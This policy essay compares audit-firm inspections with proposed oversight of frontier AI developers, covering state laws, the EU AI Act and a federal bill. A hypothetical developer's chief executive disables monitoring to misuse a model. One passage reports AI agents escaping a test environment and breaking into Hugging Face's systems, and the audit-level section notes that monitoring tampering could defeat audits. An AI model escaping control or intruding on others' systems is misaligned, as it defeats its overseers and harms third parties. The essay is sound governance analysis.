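| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% | 64 |
| EY | 37% | 28% | 5% | 64 |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% | 64 |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% | 64 |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% | 29 |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% | 27 |

Inspectors mostly choose audits that they expect to be difficult, so the 5% deficiency rate among the EY audits they inspected can't be applied to all of EY's audits. For example, a firm with 1,000 audits might have 100 hard ones and 900 easy ones. If 20% of the hard audits and 2% of the easy ones are deficient, the firm has 38 deficient audits, or 3.8% of the total. Inspectors who looked only at the hard audits would find a rate of about 20%.

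If inspectors review 54 hard audits and 10 easy ones, they should expect to find about 11 deficient audits out of 64, or 17%. If they review 24 hard ones and 40 easy ones the next year, they should expect between five and six, or 9%. The published rate would fall by almost half even if the firm's work stayed the same. A purely random sample would avoid this problem, but inspectors would then spend most of their time on easy audits.

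The rate can also understate how many audits are deficient, because inspectors look at only some areas of each audit and may miss deficiencies in the others.

A deficiency doesn't mean that the company's accounts were wrong, either. The Center for Audit Quality's *PCAOB Inspection Reports* (2026) reports that only one of the 312 audits reviewed in 2025 led a company to correct its published accounts. The center, which represents the audit industry, also cautions that results may not be comparable from year to year, yet it treats this year's lower deficiency rates as a sign of meaningful progress.

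### Better audits or a softer regulator?

The firms say they now do better audits. EY told Ho and Flook that its 5% rate was a "direct result" of spending $1 billion on technology and staff. Some evidence supports this. The rates were already falling before the SEC replaced most of the PCAOB's board in early 2026, and preliminary findings had pointed to a further improvement in the 2025 inspections. BDO and Grant Thornton also improved considerably, though they have less political influence than the Big Four and had less reason to expect favours.

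George Kramer, a lawyer who worked for the PCAOB for 12 years, suspects that the regulator has become more lenient. In CLS Blue Sky Blog's *Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good* (2026), he puts the odds that chance explains the Big Four's latest improvement at 1 in 14,000. If the earlier trend had continued, the 2025 deficiency rate would have been 14% or 17%, depending on which years he counts. The PCAOB published a staff study of the improvement when rates fell in 2024, but nothing similar about the much bigger fall in 2025.

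Kramer also describes how findings could disappear. A firm has 30 days to contest a draft report with the board and can then ask the SEC to review the final version, all confidentially. King & Spalding, a law firm that advises auditors, told them in July that there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The four reports for 2024 all had the same date, but those for 2025 were dated from May 21 to July 22, with EY's last. The PCAOB's new chair, his chief of staff and the SEC's chief accountant all used to work at EY. Kramer says he doesn't know whether they stayed out of decisions about EY, and admits that his argument builds one speculation on another.

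Some of Kramer's evidence is weaker than it looks. Deloitte's report was one of the two earliest, and its rate was as low as EY's, so a late date is only weak evidence that someone removed findings. The calculation rules out chance, but a change in the mix of audits inspected could produce a large fall without better work or softer inspectors, as the imaginary firm shows. Kramer himself wants Congress to ask whether the PCAOB changed how it selects audits.

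Inspectors reported deficiencies in about 20 of the Big Four's 256 audits in 2025. At a rate of 14%, they would have reported about 36, and at 17%, about 44. For his theory of interference to explain the whole gap, the board or the SEC would have had to clear about 16 to 24 audits that the staff thought deficient, unless the staff had already become more lenient. The firms could settle much of this question by showing the draft reports to the directors of the companies they audit, which they are free to do.

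Real improvement probably explains most of the fall up to 2024, but the public evidence isn't good enough to say how much of the 2025 fall came from better audits. The board's later decisions don't settle the question. Its plan to close its Office of the Investor Advocate (Cohn, 2026, *PCAOB reorganizes investor advocate and other offices*) suggests a softer regulator, but it has also set up five specialist enforcement units (Prickett, 2026, *PCAOB unveils specialist units to further enforcement priorities and investigate misconduct*).

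### A new board and a different kind of inspection

The SEC removed four of the PCAOB's five board members and appointed a new chair, Demetrios Logothetis, who took office in February 2026. It also cut the board's budget for the year by 9.4%, according to Law360's *SEC Approves Cuts To PCAOB Budget, Board Member Salaries*. Audit firms can't dismiss the PCAOB, but the SEC was able to replace most of its leaders at once. An examiner of AI developers could be just as vulnerable to whoever appoints its board.

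Logothetis has called inspections his first priority. According to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026), he wants inspectors to use each firm's internal assessments to identify risky clients and areas of the accounts, which he says could mean inspecting more audits. He also wants them to focus on the firm's quality control system. Reviews of individual audits would serve "as validation", he said in *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses*.

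The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) includes a focus on quality control. The Big Four and the Center for Audit Quality appear to support it, according to Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB set to consider draft strategic plan as stakeholders push competing priorities*.

His case is partly about sampling. In a June speech quoted in CFO Brew's *PCAOB chair charts new course for audit inspections*, he said that inspectors review a "non-statistical sample" of a firm's audits and draw conclusions about the whole firm from it, with little direct testing of its quality control. He is right that this inference is weak. Quality control affects every audit a firm does, so inspectors could learn more by testing it directly than by reviewing another few dozen sets of work papers.

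Using the firm's own assessments to choose audits is riskier. The firm now has no influence over the selection, but if inspectors start from its list of risky clients, a firm that knows it did a bad audit can leave that client off. The KPMG case adds to this concern because the people who used the stolen lists worked in the department responsible for the firm's quality control. The PCAOB could guard against this by continuing to choose some audits at random and checking whether the firm had rated the bad ones as safe.

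In Thomson Reuters' *PCAOB chairman Logothetis plans overhaul of audit inspections to protect investors*, Logothetis compares his plan with the Federal Aviation Administration's oversight of airlines. He says the agency checks an airline's records and internal processes, not 30 or 55 chosen aircraft. He adds that audit firms have a "natural incentive" to do good work, because bad work would put them out of business. That incentive is weaker for audit firms than for airlines, because everyone finds out about a plane crash, while a bad audit can go unnoticed for years if the company doesn't fail. It would be weaker still for an AI developer whose executives misused a model that outsiders didn't know existed.

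### The outside reviewer that the board dropped

The new approach depends on QC 1000, a quality control standard that the previous board adopted in 2024 and the new board relaxed in September 2026. The SEC approved the changes on November 2 (Bramwell, 2026, *SEC Approval of QC 1000 Amendments a 'Significant Milestone for the PCAOB'*). The standard takes effect on December 15.

Some of the changes are modest, such as letting firms choose the date of their annual evaluation and requiring them to keep the records for five years instead of seven. Another change could matter more. According to the PCAOB (2026), a firm that finds a deficiency in one audit will have to look for similar ones elsewhere only if the deficiency led, or could lead, to an opinion that was wrong or lacked enough evidence.

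The most disputed change removes a requirement in the 2024 version that any firm auditing more than 100 listed companies have at least one independent person assess how it judged its own quality control. Firms objected to the requirement, and some said they couldn't find qualified people. Logothetis argued that the reviewer couldn't reliably resist commercial pressure, because the firm would choose, pay, evaluate and possibly remove that person. He said a real safeguard would need someone independent to control the reviewer's appointment and pay, which would be difficult to arrange at a private firm (Ho, 2026, *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*).

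Members of the PCAOB's Investor Advisory Group wanted to keep some form of independent challenge, and thought the board had overestimated its cost. George Botic, the only member left from the old board, voted for the package but regretted losing the reviewer entirely. The board had considered keeping the requirement for the five firms that audit more than 500 listed companies, and Botic doubted that those firms would have had much trouble paying for a reviewer or recruiting one.

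Logothetis's objection is a good one, but it applies equally to auditors, whom companies choose, pay and can replace. It is a reason to have someone else appoint the reviewer. The board's decision leaves the largest firms to judge their own quality control without a reviewer, while the board plans to rely more on their conclusions.

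## What outsiders can examine at AI developers today

No American regulator can yet send examiners into an AI developer on a routine visit, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Illinois has come closest among the states, with a law that requires large developers to hire an auditor every year from 2028. The European Commission can demand documents from developers and test their models. The FRONTIER Act, a bill in Congress, would add government-licensed reviewers.

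| Decision | Illinois act | EU AI Act | FRONTIER Act (a bill), for the largest developers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Who orders the review? | The legislature, every year | The Commission, when it sees a need | Congress, at least twice a year; a Commerce Department official can order more |
| Who pays? | The developer | The Act doesn't charge the developer | The developer |
| Who sets the scope? | The legislature sets the subjects, and the developer's own framework fills them in | The Commission, within limits in the Act | Congress and the licensed reviewer |
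| Who sets the criteria? | The legislature and the developer | EU legislators, with detail from a voluntary code | The reviewer, in a plan that the government approves |
| Who picks the sample? | The auditor, from "reasonably necessary" materials | The Commission or its experts | The reviewer |
| Who sees the result? | The developer in full; officials and the public with redactions | The Commission, which must protect trade secrets | The government and the developer at the same time; the public with redactions |
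| Who can force correction? | Nobody, through the audit itself; the attorney general can sue over breaches of the act | The Commission, through orders and fines | Nobody in ordinary cases; the Secretary of Commerce can suspend a model in an emergency |

California and New York aren't in the table because their laws don't order a review at all.

### The Illinois audit

The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) covers companies that have trained a model with more than $10^{26}$ computing operations and took in more than $500 million in the previous year. From January 1, 2028, each company must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" that describes how it manages catastrophic risks. It must also hire an independent auditor every year to check that it has met this duty and several related ones, such as not misleading people about its risks.

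The company chooses and pays the auditor, and can replace it. Neither may have a financial interest in the other, and the fee can't depend on the result. The auditor also needs experience working with people who understand the safety of frontier models. But no public body licenses these auditors or inspects their work, as the PCAOB does for financial auditors.

The act does take one important choice away from management. Fenwright, the fictional developer, could leave its research cluster out of its SOC 2 report. In Illinois, the framework has to apply to the company's frontier models, which are defined by how much computing went into training them, whether or not they are for sale. Fenwright's unreleased model would be in scope if its training passed the computing threshold. The framework must also cover ten subjects, including the security of unreleased weights and the risks of using models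 inside the company.

The company still decides what to promise on each subject. Suppose one developer writes that its head of security "reviews" requests for access to weights, and another writes that two people, one of them an outside director, must approve each request. The auditor checks each company against its own commitment, so the first could pass with weak controls while the second fails with much stronger ones. Josephine Schwab, a research associate at the Arcadia Impact AI Governance Taskforce, makes this objection to New York's law in *The RAISE Act Still Lacks A Meaningful Third-Party Assessment Regime*, arguing that fining companies for breaking their own frameworks rewards those that promise little.

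Other parts of the act reduce this problem. The framework is public, so anyone can point out a weak promise, and the company must publish a justification for any material change within 30 days. The auditor also has to give "a detailed assessment" of the company's internal controls. The auditor could therefore call a control inadequate even if the company followed it, although the act doesn't require the auditor to judge whether the framework is good enough.

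### What the auditor can see, and who can see the report

The auditor gets access to "all materials reasonably necessary" for the job, including unredacted versions of whatever the company has published under the act. The clause doesn't mention staff interviews or access to computer systems. An auditor could argue that generally accepted auditing standards, which the act also requires, are hard to meet without them, but the act doesn't name anyone to settle that dispute.

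The company can also impose security rules, such as requiring the auditor to read documents on its premises and restricting note-taking, copying and the removal of materials. There is good reason for such rules, since a stolen file on a model's weaknesses could do real harm. But an auditor who can't keep notes may have few work papers, so someone who later doubted the audit might have no way to find out what the auditor had tested.

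The auditor's report would have to describe the information the auditor reviewed, so a careful reader might notice if the company had withheld something important. The attorney general could also argue in court that a company that withheld information had failed to get the audit the act requires. The penalty for a first violation is at most $1 million, which is less than 18 hours of revenue for a company that only just qualifies for the act. The penalty for each later violation is at most $3 million.

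Within 30 days of getting the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. It must also send the same copy to the attorney general and to the state's emergency management agency, which administers the act. If either asks for access to the report, it still receives a version "with redactions". The company makes those redactions itself, to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, and must explain them.

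Another clause exempts any unredacted report in officials' possession from freedom-of-information requests. Legislators evidently thought officials might obtain one, perhaps in a lawsuit, but the clause doesn't give officials a right to demand it. In a bank examination, by contrast, the supervisor owns the report.

### Would the audit catch a chief executive?

Suppose Fenwright's chief executive switches off the monitoring on the unreleased model and uses it to break into a rival's email. The break-in is probably a crime, but the Illinois audit is about catastrophic risk, and the act defines that narrowly. A single incident must threaten to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or to destroy more than $1 billion of property. The model must also do one of the following:

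- give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carry out a cyberattack or a serious crime with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evade the control of its developer or user.

Reading a rival's email wouldn't meet the threshold for harm. Even a far more destructive attack might not count, because the chief executive would be supervising it. The definition fits a model that acts by itself much better than one that obeys the wrong person. It would also miss most attempts to use a model to gain political power, unless they involved one of those weapons or the model escaped control.

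The act comes closer to addressing leadership misuse when it lists, among the framework's subjects, how the company protects unreleased weights from "unauthorized modification or transfer by internal or external parties". Executives are internal parties, so an auditor could ask what stops the chief executive from copying the weights to a private server, or from ordering an engineer to retrain the model without its safeguards. But the wording doesn't cover someone who only runs the model, because that neither modifies nor transfers the weights. And if Fenwright's rules let the chief executive authorise anything, it doesn't cover what the chief executive does to the weights either, because none of it would be "unauthorized".

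The auditor's assessment of internal controls is more promising. It must include the "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying out the framework. Suppose Fenwright's framework says that the head of safety must approve any wide internal use of a new model, and the auditor finds that the chief executive has overruled the head of safety twice and that nobody told the board. The auditor could reasonably report that the head of safety lacks the power the job needs. This is the most likely way for a problem with the chief executive to get into the report, although the auditor would be examining the head of safety's authority and might never see what the chief executive did with the model.

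Staff could also report problems internally. The act requires an anonymous channel for employees who manage the risk of serious incidents, and the company must share their reports with its officers and directors every quarter. It doesn't have to share a report with an officer or director accused in it. Employees can use the channel to report a danger from catastrophic risk or a breach of the act, but the email break-in might not qualify as either.

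Fenwright could close much of this gap itself by adding a rule to its framework that nobody, including the chief executive, may run an unreleased model without monitoring. The auditor would then have to check compliance with that rule, and the attorney general could seek a penalty if the chief executive broke it. But Illinois doesn't require any developer to adopt one.

### California and New York collect documents

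California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in its final version in March, takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that the two laws require identical frameworks and share a definition of catastrophic risk. The Illinois definition is nearly the same, so the email break-in would fall outside all three definitions.

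Neither law requires an audit. Developers must describe how they use outside assessors, but they choose the assessors themselves, and Schwab points out that hiring a perfunctory consultant satisfies the New York act as well as hiring a rigorous evaluator. Developers must also report serious incidents, within 72 hours in New York and normally within 15 days in California.

New York has begun to build a regulator. The New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* puts an office for AI inside the Department of Financial Services, which also examines the state's banks. Large developers must register with the office, name anyone who owns 5% or more of the company if it is privately held, and usually send a summary every three months of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. They also share the office's operating costs.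 The office made its first full-time hire in September 2026 (Spangler, *NYS' new AI oversight office gets first full-time hire, Gov. Hochul announces*, 2026). In November the attorney general announced a separate unit to enforce the act (EconoTimes, *New York Attorney General Creates AI Unit to Enforce RAISE Act*, 2026).

The office resembles a bank supervisor in its place in government and its funding, but the act doesn't give it a bank supervisor's power to inspect. It can make rules, and the act specifically lets it consider new reporting requirements, such as more information after an incident. It could probably use that power to learn much more about developers, but only from what they submit in writing.

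*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), an American Enterprise Institute comparison of the three state laws, makes the case for starting with disclosure on the grounds that AI changes faster than detailed rules can. That is a good reason not to write today's favourite safeguards into a statute, but a weaker reason to withhold inspection powers, because an examiner can check who used a model last month without legislators first deciding which safeguards work best.

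In late October, two New York legislators proposed going further with the RAISE Act 2.0, a bill that would require state-licensed independent examiners to evaluate developers' safety practices and risk assessments, according to StateScoop's *New York’s RAISE Act 2.0 would expand AI oversight* (2026). It would cover companies that have spent more than $1 billion developing frontier models over three years, even if they have no public product. The bill would also let the office limit the computing power a developer uses for training when necessary to reduce catastrophic risks.

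### The European Commission can test a model

The EU AI Act gives the European Commission powers closer to an examiner's. Under Article 91, the Commission can demand the technical documents that developers of general-purpose models must keep, and any further information it needs to check compliance. Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, and can require access to the model through its programming interface or other technical means, including source code. On the Act's timetable, these powers began on August 2, 2026.

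The Commission can evaluate a model only if the documents it has received aren't enough to judge compliance, or if it wants to investigate a systemic risk, for instance after a warning from the Act's panel of independent scientists. It must first consult a board of member states' representatives. Unlike the FDIC with banks, it can't examine a model just because a year has passed. If it finds a problem, it can require the developer to reduce the risk or take the model off the European market. Fines for breaking the rules or refusing access can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €300 million, about a hundred times the highest penalty for a single violation in Illinois.

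"Systemic risk" in the EU is also broader than catastrophic risk in Illinois. It includes serious harm to public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole, with no minimum number of deaths, so it could cover an executive's use of a model to manipulate an election. But the Act generally excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Fenwright's chief executive is using an unreleased model. The Commission could ask about the model if it were closely tied to a product on sale in Europe, but Fenwright would have a reasonable argument for refusing.

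### What the FRONTIER Act would add

Representative Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) in July 2026 with five original cosponsors from both parties, according to *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (Ripon Advance, 2026). Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* that the bill comes from a broader proposal, the Great American AI Act.

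Its first layer is an annual compliance audit much like the one in Illinois, but the wording on access is better because it adds records, personnel and systems to the materials the auditor can see. An auditor at Fenwright could therefore interview the engineer who switched off the monitoring and look at the cluster's access logs, if this were reasonably necessary for checking the framework.

The second layer applies to developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending over three years. Each would have to hire an "independent verification organisation" licensed by the Commerce Department. To get a licence, the organisation would have to submit a plan setting out its methods, and an official would have to find every part of the plan adequate. The organisation would then judge both whether the developer's framework, governance and safeguards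 are good enough and whether the developer follows them. The developer would still choose and pay the organisation, but would no longer write the criteria.

Several other features would make it harder for a developer to manage the result:

- The reviewer decides how often to report, with a minimum of once every six months.
- Each report goes to the government and the developer at the same time, so the developer can't soften it first.
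- The report must describe any material limit on scope or access.
- Officials can order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident, and can see the unredacted report and supporting materials on request.

Judging whether safeguards are good enough is much harder than checking whether someone followed a rule. The bill's test is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, and two competent reviewers could easily disagree about that. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very difficult to build tests that reliably measure what assessors want to know. (Researchers have proposed deeper audits and direct supervision as well.)

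The bill also does little to make developers correct the problems a reviewer finds. After a critical report, the developer has 14 days to describe what it has done or will do about the recommendations, and the reviewer then gives an opinion on whether that is adequate. But the bill sets no penalty for a developer that describes too little or carries out none of what it described. The government can intervene directly only when a model poses an imminent catastrophic risk. The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use, and anyone who deliberately broke the order could go to prison for up to ten years.

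An emergency order can apply to internal use by "particular persons", so the Secretary could in theory bar a chief executive from using a model while still allowing researchers to use it. The bill would also make developers report any unauthorised access to a model's weights within 72 hours. Illinois and New York require a report only if the access leads to death or injury, or causes harm on a catastrophic scale. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk is also slightly wider, because it adds cyber weapons to the weapons that a model might help someone build. An executive who directed such work could fall within the definition, but only if the work risked a disaster on the same scale as in the Illinois act.

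But the bill would also stop states from enforcing "new substantive obligations" on developers in third-party auditing, transparency and incident reporting. That would probably end the Illinois audit, although the state could argue that a law enacted before the bill isn't "new". It would also block the examiners that New York legislators have proposed. With these state measures blocked, little oversight would remain if a future Congress or administration weakened the federal system.

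### The Federal Trade Commission's questions

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, already demands information that developers haven't offered. In October 2026, it confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026). Later that month, it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands (Axios, *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe*, 2026).

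The FTC wrote the questions, so in this case an outside authority set the scope. The companies can ask the FTC to narrow a demand, and the FTC has to go to court to enforce one. But the companies can't exclude a research cluster by defining the review around a product. The executives also have to answer personally, which even the Illinois auditor can't require.

This is an investigation into possible violations, however, not a routine examination. Bank examiners visit even healthy banks on a schedule, whereas the FTC starts when it suspects something and doesn't have to look again after it closes a case. The violations it looks for are unfair or deceptive practices. If Fenwright had told customers that nobody could use its models without monitoring, the FTC could treat the chief executive's secret use as evidence that the company had deceived them. Without such a statement, the FTC would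 have a harder case.

An investigation also tends to make a company defensive, because anything it hands over may end up in a complaint. Examiners who visit every year are more likely to hear about small problems early, though Silicon Valley Bank failed even after its examiners had found problems there.

### Evaluators who need the company's consent

Much of what outsiders know about unreleased models comes from voluntary evaluations. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and government bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute get access by agreement with developers. They have expertise that few regulators can match, and they can test a model before release without waiting for legislation. The auditors in the White House accord also depend on the companies' agreement.

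Because outside examiners need the developer's consent, the developer can limit what they see, how long they have and what they publish. METR disclosed in its 2025 report on OpenAI's GPT-5 that OpenAI's communications and legal teams had required review and approval of the text before publication. In July 2026, AI agents escaped from an internal test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Ben Snyder of the advocacy group Encode AI told StateScoop that outside researchers who looked into the incident got limited information and only a few days. Encode AI campaigns for laws like the RAISE Act 2.0, so it has a reason to stress these limits, but a company that invites reviewers in can set such terms.

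Employees also need the company's consent to talk to evaluators. On October 9, 2026, OpenAI announced that it had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, for what it called a "breach of trust". According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the company said an investigation had found that they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out".

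The researchers dispute this and accuse OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was how Korbak had communicated with METR, and said that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three wrote that they feared the company's communication about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement about safety.

The public evidence doesn't settle which account is right, and both could be partly true, since someone can break an information policy while doing what they believe the job requires. Either way, OpenAI wrote the policy, investigated the alleged breach and decided the punishment. Even if OpenAI was right about the three researchers, an employee at another developer who reads about the case may well tell an evaluator less, whereas a nuclear plant worker in the same position could go to the resident inspector.

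The Illinois act would only partly protect an employee who spoke to an evaluator. Its main whistleblower clause covers reports to state officials, federal authorities and certain people inside the company, and California's SB 53 has a similar list. Neither list includes outside evaluators, and the Illinois list also omits the auditor that the act requires the company to hire. A separate amendment to the Illinois Whistleblower Act protects employees who disclose a violation of the AI law in good faith and doesn't specify whom they must tell, so it might protect someone at Fenwright who told the auditor that the chief executive had broken the framework. If the framework had no rule about the chief executive's use of the model, the employee would have no violation to disclose and would have to rely on other laws.

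## Deciding which features to carry over to AI developers

A public supervisor wouldn't have to wait for that employee to come forward, because it could send someone to question Fenwright's engineers. Wills's *The Case for Supervising Frontier AI Developers* proposes this kind of supervision, modelled largely on bank supervision. Supervisors would read internal documents, observe meetings and interview employees at every level. They would also have discretion over how to respond, from giving informal advice to delaying a release or revoking a licence.

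The law would bar developers from certain activities, such as training a model with more than a set amount of computing power, unless they submit to supervision. At first, supervisors would mainly collect reports and pass on good safety practices from one developer to another. They would intervene more forcefully if they found serious risks. They would also learn about models that a developer uses only internally, such as the one on Fenwright's research cluster.

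A more intensive version, dedicated continuous supervision, would give each developer its own team of supervisors to monitor it all year instead of visiting at intervals. The Federal Reserve has used teams like this for the largest banks.

*Frontier AI Auditing*, by Miles Brundage and 47 co-authors, proposes relying mainly on private auditors, partly because governments may lack the expertise and speed to do the job alone. (Some of the co-authors work for organisations that evaluate AI models and would probably gain business from the proposal.) The auditors would look at the whole company, including its internal use of models, and consider four kinds of risk: deliberate misuse, unintended behaviour by AI systems, weak information security, and social harms such as addiction to AI.

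### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and co-authors grade audits on four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), based on how much confidence each audit justifies. The costs and dates below are their rough estimates from January 2026.

| Level | Length | What the auditor can see | Cost | When it might be feasible |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, from the outside, and a few internal documents | $300,000 to $600,000 | Already |
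| AAL-2, moderate | Months | Part of the inner workings of key systems, safety documents, records of decisions, staff in several departments | $1 million or more | Early to mid-2026 |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | Every model, and any system, process or decision | Several million dollars a year | Possibly early 2027 |
| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of that, plus tamper-evident logs and the hardware | Several million dollars a year | Possibly late 2027 |

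The dates for the top two levels assumed that large investments would begin soon.

An AAL-1 audit can find problems that show up in standard tests, such as a model's ability to write working attack code. The auditor mostly takes the company's word for the rest. At Fenwright, an auditor might spend three weeks testing Fen without hearing about the research cluster.

At AAL-2, the auditor repeats some of the company's own tests and compares written policies with what staff say they do. This can expose sloppy work, cherry-picked results and rules that people ignore. The engineer who switched off the monitoring might mention it in an interview. But the auditor still assumes the company isn't actively deceiving anyone, and could easily miss an undisclosed model.

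At AAL-3, everything the company does is in scope by default, and the auditor reviews exceptions to safety rules as managers make them, which would include the chief executive's order to switch off the monitoring. Someone other than the company pays the auditor, and an oversight body reads the unredacted reports. Tampering with the monitoring system or collusion among several parties could still defeat the audit, and a chief executive who controls the monitoring staff might be able to arrange both.

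AAL-4 borrows from the verification of arms control treaties. Auditors plan for a rich, determined company that cheats whenever it can. Several independent teams make unannounced inspections, and whistleblowers can earn rewards. An audit at this level should detect even fairly small hidden computing jobs and copies of a model with the safeguards removed. Misuse by a company's leaders would look much like this.

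*Frontier AI Auditing* recommends AAL-1 as a minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. Neither level works well for misuse by a company's leaders, because both depend on the company's honesty. But the paper also suggests more assurance for the risks that worry people most, or for those where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A developer could combine an AAL-2 audit of its products with a much deeper check of who can use its unreleased models. The price shouldn't be an obstacle, since even $5 million a year is only 1% of revenue for a company just large enough to fall under the Illinois act.

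### Scope set by the authority: carries over

Bank examiners can set their own scope because the law gives them authority over the whole bank, not just one of its products. A legislature could give examiners the same authority over AI developers, and *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) gives good reasons for doing so. The paper proposes applying the law to any company that spends more than a set amount on AI research and development, for example $1 billion a year.

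The usual alternative is a threshold for the computing power used to train a model, such as the $10^{26}$ operations in the Illinois act. Ball and Ramakrishnan point to o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics but almost certainly fell below that threshold. If Fenwright's unreleased model were similarly efficient, the Illinois framework wouldn't have to cover it.

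Rules about models also miss some risks that come from how a company behaves. A developer might secretly remove a safeguard against sabotage by its own staff, or use a powerful model to make money on the financial markets. Both examples come from the same paper, and both are close to leadership misuse because top executives would probably make those decisions.

Ball and Ramakrishnan list options from disclosure to inspections as intensive as those at nuclear plants, but they don't endorse any of them or argue for examiners specifically. They also co-wrote *Frontier AI Auditing* with Brundage and others, so the two papers aren't independent when they both favour looking at the whole company. The argument is still sound. *Frontier AI Auditing* calls it an "abstraction error" to judge a whole company by one well-protected product.

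AI examiners would start without the decades of experience behind the bank examiners' handbook. That would make it harder to decide what matters, but they could still ask many of the most important questions. For example, they could ask who can run an unreleased model even if they didn't know exactly how dangerous it is.

Ball and Ramakrishnan count five to ten American firms at the frontier, few enough for each to have its own team of examiners. But examiners would also have few firms to compare. If every developer let its chief executive use new models unmonitored, for example, the practice would look normal to them.

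The law would also need to limit the supervisor's remit. Wills warns that the remit may grow over time, which would add to the burden on companies and distract from the most serious risks. A sensible remit would cover severe harm and the control of powerful models, and leave matters such as advertising claims to other agencies.

### Compelled access: carries over, but only with a new law

Banks and nuclear operators let examiners in partly because they could lose the right to operate if they refused. An American developer doesn't need a licence to train a model, so it would lose less by refusing. Congress or a state would have to create the power to examine and the penalty for refusing.

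Developers can reasonably object that examiners would put their secrets at risk. If an examiner took away a copy of a model's weights, the copy could be stolen too. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests that auditors work on the company's premises, or in a secure computing environment where they can test a model without removing anything and the company can't watch the tests. OpenMined, which makes privacy software, has tried secure environments with Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute, but only on small systems that weren't in production.

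This objection is weaker for misuse by a company's leaders. To find out what Fenwright's chief executive did, an examiner mainly needs access logs, internal messages and interviews, none of which require moving the weights.

### When American inspectors need a warrant

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches of businesses as well as homes. Without the owner's consent, inspectors therefore usually need a warrant or some other form of independent review, but they don't need to suspect a violation. In *Johnson v. Smith* (2024), the Tenth Circuit, a federal appeals court, explained that a judge can issue an inspection warrant because enough time has passed since the last visit. A law requiring yearly examinations of AI developers could work on that basis.

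There is an exception for "closely regulated" industries, which inspectors can sometimes enter without a warrant. The leading case is the Supreme Court's *New York v. Burger* (1987). Five plainclothes police officers inspected a junkyard in Brooklyn and found stolen cars and parts. The court upheld the inspection and set three conditions for others like it:

- The government has a substantial interest in regulating the business.
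- The regulation wouldn't work properly if inspectors had to get a warrant first.
- The law does the job of a warrant. It tells owners to expect inspections for specific purposes, and it limits the inspectors' discretion over time, place and scope.

The Supreme Court made the exception harder to use in *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015). Los Angeles had let police demand a hotel's guest register on the spot, and an owner who refused faced up to six months in jail. The court struck the rule down, five to four, because owners could not ask a neutral decision-maker to review the demand before they faced a penalty. It said it had recognised only four closely regulated industries in 45 years: liquor, firearms, mining and junkyards. Hotels didn't qualify, since nothing inherent in running one poses "a clear and significant risk to the public welfare". Little, in *Opinion analysis*, reads the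 decision as a restriction on the older doctrine.

AI developers could become a fifth industry that the government may inspect without a warrant, but probably not yet. It is easier to argue that they pose a serious risk than that hotels do. Being new needn't count against them either. In *Donovan v. Dewey*, the Supreme Court upheld inspections of mines without a warrant and remarked that it would be absurd if new industries such as nuclear power could never have such inspections. It quoted that remark in the junkyard case. But the exception also requires regulation so thorough that owners can't help expecting inspectors. California, New York and Illinois mostly collect documents from developers or make them hire auditors, and none sends inspectors.

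A licence would help, because a company that accepts one knows its conditions. In a case about a gun dealer, the Supreme Court held that someone who takes a federal firearms licence knows that inspectors will check the stock and records. But the licence has to be part of a real system of inspection. Los Angeles hotels didn't count as closely regulated just because the city requires every business to have a licence.

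An AI licence that relied on consent alone to justify inspections would be open to the same legal challenge as Kansas's kennel licence. Kansas treats anyone who accepts that licence as having consented to unannounced inspections. A couple whose business trains bird dogs sued, and the Tenth Circuit sent the case back to a lower court to decide whether such kennels are closely regulated and, if so, whether the inspections are reasonable. According to the Animal Legal & Historical Center, the Tenth Circuit also revived the couple's claim that the state can't make a licence depend on giving up Fourth Amendment rights.

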